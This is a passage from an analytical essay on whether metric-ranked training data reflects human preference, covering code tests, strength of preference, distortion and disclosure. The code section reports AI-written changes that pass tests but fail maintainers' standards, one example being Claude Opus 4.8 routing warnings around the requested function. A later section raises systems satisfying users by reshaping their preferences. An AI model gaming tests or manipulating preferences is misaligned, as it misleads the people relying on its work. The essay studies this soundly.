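This standard applies equally to human-labelled data, since people may dislike a model trained on their own choices. It also limits the claim to the people and the question tested. Gehrmann notes that raters' culture and experience can change their judgements drastically, so a test with professional translators may not show what ordinary readers prefer.

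### Code that passes its tests

For code, "preference" may be the wrong word. A user who asks for a sorting function wants it to sort, and a function that doesn't is wrong, whatever anyone prefers. Nechnech and colleagues label functions by running tests, so it seems more accurate to say that they train for correctness.

That is reasonable if the tests cover everything the user needs, but often they don't. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes for real problems in open-source software. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and decided whether they would merge each one into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

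The maintainers were strict with human code too, accepting only 68% of a sample of changes that the projects had merged in the past. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Averaged over five models, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

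Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others were incorrect even though they had passed the tests, because they broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem. Tests can therefore miss errors as well as matters of preference.

The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

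Newer benchmarks are meant to measure what the tests miss. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked with maintainers to write grading criteria for the maintainers' own projects. One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text as it would if the function handled every line, so both versions get the same result on a test of the output. Claude's version fails the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function might affect only the first line of a warning.

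Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives a solution zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge, and otherwise a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Its graders are tests, scripts and language models, so it too is a programmatic metric. A developer who trained on rankings made with it would still be using synthetic preferences, although probably ones closer to what maintainers want.

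*SWE-IF* (2025) adds non-functional instructions to existing coding benchmarks and uses software to check whether models follow them. Across 31 models, a score that combined correct function with instruction following correlated most strongly with human preference, so functional tests alone left out something users cared about.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI describes a benchmark problem whose tests import a function by a specific name that a valid solution doesn't need to use. In a DPO pipeline, such a test could mark a correct program as rejected.

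Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI-written fixes for slow software and found that only one in nine included a test of performance. Fixes with such a test were no more likely to be merged. A merge shows that a maintainer accepted the change, but it is weak evidence that the software became faster.

### Strength of preference across prompts

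Human comparisons have been the standard so far, but they leave out information too. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, by Whitfill and Slocum, proves that no training algorithm given only which response is better can always find the model a developer would most prefer.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their datasets are identical, so any algorithm gives both developers the same model, even though they need different ones.

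A larger example shows how a high win rate can hide harm. Suppose a pharmacy changes the style of 100 translated messages. In 95 of them, the new wording is slightly more natural, which is worth 1 point of welfare to the patient. In the other 5, it makes the dosage wrong, which costs 40 points. The new style wins 95% of comparisons, but the average change in welfare is

$$\frac{95\times1-5\times40}{100}=-1.05$$

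More generally, if a share $h$ of prompts lose $L$ points each and the rest gain $g$, average welfare falls whenever

$$\frac{L}{g}>\frac{1-h}{h}$$

Each loss has to be more than 19 times as large as each gain when 5% of prompts are harmed, and more than 99 times as large when 1% are.

DPO would move the model toward the new style. Suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of message apart, so the new style has the same implicit margin $m$ over the old one everywhere. The average DPO loss is then

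$$-0.95\log\sigma(m)-0.05\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its minimum is at $m=\log 19$, or about 2.9, which makes the new style more likely. A regression loss that uses the true changes in welfare gives the opposite result:

$$0.95\,(m-1)^2+0.05\,(m+40)^2$$

This has its minimum at $m=-1.05$, the average change in welfare, so training makes the new style less likely.

Collecting more human choices would help less than one might expect. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with welfare as the reward. For a message with the wrong dosage, 1,000 people would almost certainly all choose the old version. From those choices, the developer could infer only that the difference in welfare is probably greater than about 5.8 points. If the developer used 5.8 instead of 40, the new style would appear to raise average welfare by 0.66.

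Whitfill and Slocum make a related objection to Bradley-Terry. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are the same, but the second improvement matters far more.

One reply is that every message was ranked correctly, so a model that recognised dosages could use the new style for the 95 messages and the old style for the other 5. The problem arises only when improving some outputs makes others worse, which seems to happen in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during DPO, and 27% had a higher loss than at the start, although a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer.

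Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and it reportedly took about 6–10% longer per pair than choosing a winner. The team then trained a model to match its implicit margins to these amounts.

On new pairs, this model favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for DPO. When pairs were weighted by how much people said they would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed only in style, DPO did better, at 66.7% compared with 55.6%. The amounts therefore seem to have shifted the model's improvements toward pairs that people considered important. However, the payments were hypothetical, and people might not have paid the amounts they stated.

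The scores in a metric pipeline may not measure how much an error matters. If a speech model reads "fifty milligrams" instead of "fifteen milligrams", the word error rate rises by the same amount as if it had read "a" instead of "the". Training on the size of the score gap as well as the ranking would therefore not teach the model that the dosage error is worse.

### When users want different things

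Averages across people create a second problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the average utility that a method achieves with the best average it could have achieved. They call the worst-case ratio between the two "distortion". Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person's choices follow a separate Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(\text{person } i \text{ chooses A over B})=\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u_i(A)-u_i(B))\big)$$

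Here $u_i$ is the person's utility, and a larger $\kappa$ makes choices less random. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

For $\kappa=5$, this is about 2.5. A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20% of users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 80% value B at 0.1 and A at 0:

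| | 20% of users | 80% of users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Utility of B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Chance of choosing A | 99% | 38% | 50% |

The comparisons look like a tie, although A gives users 2.5 times as much utility on average. The minority's strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one, because nobody can choose A more than 100% of the time. If there are many responses like B, no method can identify A from the choices.

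For large $\kappa$, RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about $\kappa$, twice this minimum, and it can grow exponentially under a KL constraint. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash Learning from Human Feedback reaches the minimum with or without the constraint. This method seeks a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat on average.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one depends on comparisons that mostly involve a response the reference policy rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential case can occur when the compared outputs come from the reference policy, as they do in many metric pipelines. They also note that many repeated comparisons from the same person would reveal that person's utilities.

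A metric trained on ratings could do better than human comparisons in this example. COMET learns by minimising squared error, which pushes its score toward the average rating. If users rated the responses by utility, the averages would be 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B, so the metric would rank A first, while a reward model trained on the pairwise choices would learn only that the two tie. This advantage requires people to use the rating scale in the same way, which they often don't.

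### Whether preference should be the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question the goal of aligning AI to human preferences. They argue that people form preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not basic facts about a person, and that they can change with experience or adapt to bad circumstances. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards.

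Later papers extend this criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) applies it to DPO and AI-labelled preferences, objecting that developers substitute preferences for values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interacting with an AI system shapes what people want. A system might therefore satisfy its users by changing their preferences, and a measure of satisfaction alone would not reveal this. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that even coherent, widely shared preferences can harm a society, and that people who think about which AI they want would choose accuracy over flattery.

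The criticism is weaker for the tasks where metric pipelines are most common. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward-based training for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh the relevant values against one another. They also point out that RLHF annotators usually judge how good a response is of its kind, such as how well it follows instructions, rather than how good it is for the user's life as a whole. Judging whether a recording is clear or a translation is complete is likewise judging how good it is of its kind.

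For such tasks, their proposal may even favour some metrics over raw preferences. A translation metric trained on errors that professionals marked as minor, major or critical is closer to a professional standard than a crowd worker's choice between two texts. But a standard also needs the agreement of the people it affects, and a developer who downloads a metric has usually not asked readers whether they agree with it. Someone also has to judge whether the model meets the standard, and asking users remains a useful check on that judgement even if their preferences are not the final goal.

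### What a paper should disclose

A paper that describes metric-trained models as aligned to human preference should give readers enough information to judge the claim:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Metric | The exact version, what human judgements it learned from (if any), and whether it or a related metric also appears in the evaluation |
| Pairing rule | Which model produced the candidates, how many there were, how the pipeline chose pairs and combined metrics, and how it handled ties |
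| Human agreement rate | How often people chose the same output as the metric in a blind check of the actual training pairs, with the number of pairs and ties |
| Human evaluation after training | A blind comparison of new outputs from the starting and trained models, with the number of judgements, the margin of error and any severe failures |

The agreement rate is easier to interpret if two people judge some of the same pairs. If they agree with each other only 70% of the time, a metric that agrees with them 65% of the time does almost as well as a person. Teams that train in rounds should measure the rate again each round.

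The final evaluation should also measure how much better or worse each output is. In the pharmacy example, a 95% win rate would look excellent, and only the size of the five losses would show that patients were worse off.

Li and colleagues report all four items for English-Spanish translation, but the improvement they measured was small enough that it could be due to chance, so their report does not establish that people prefer the trained model. Peng and colleagues report the metrics and the pairing rule for their voice-extraction model but no controlled listening test. Their results support a narrower description, such as "trained with DPO on WavLM-ranked pairs".
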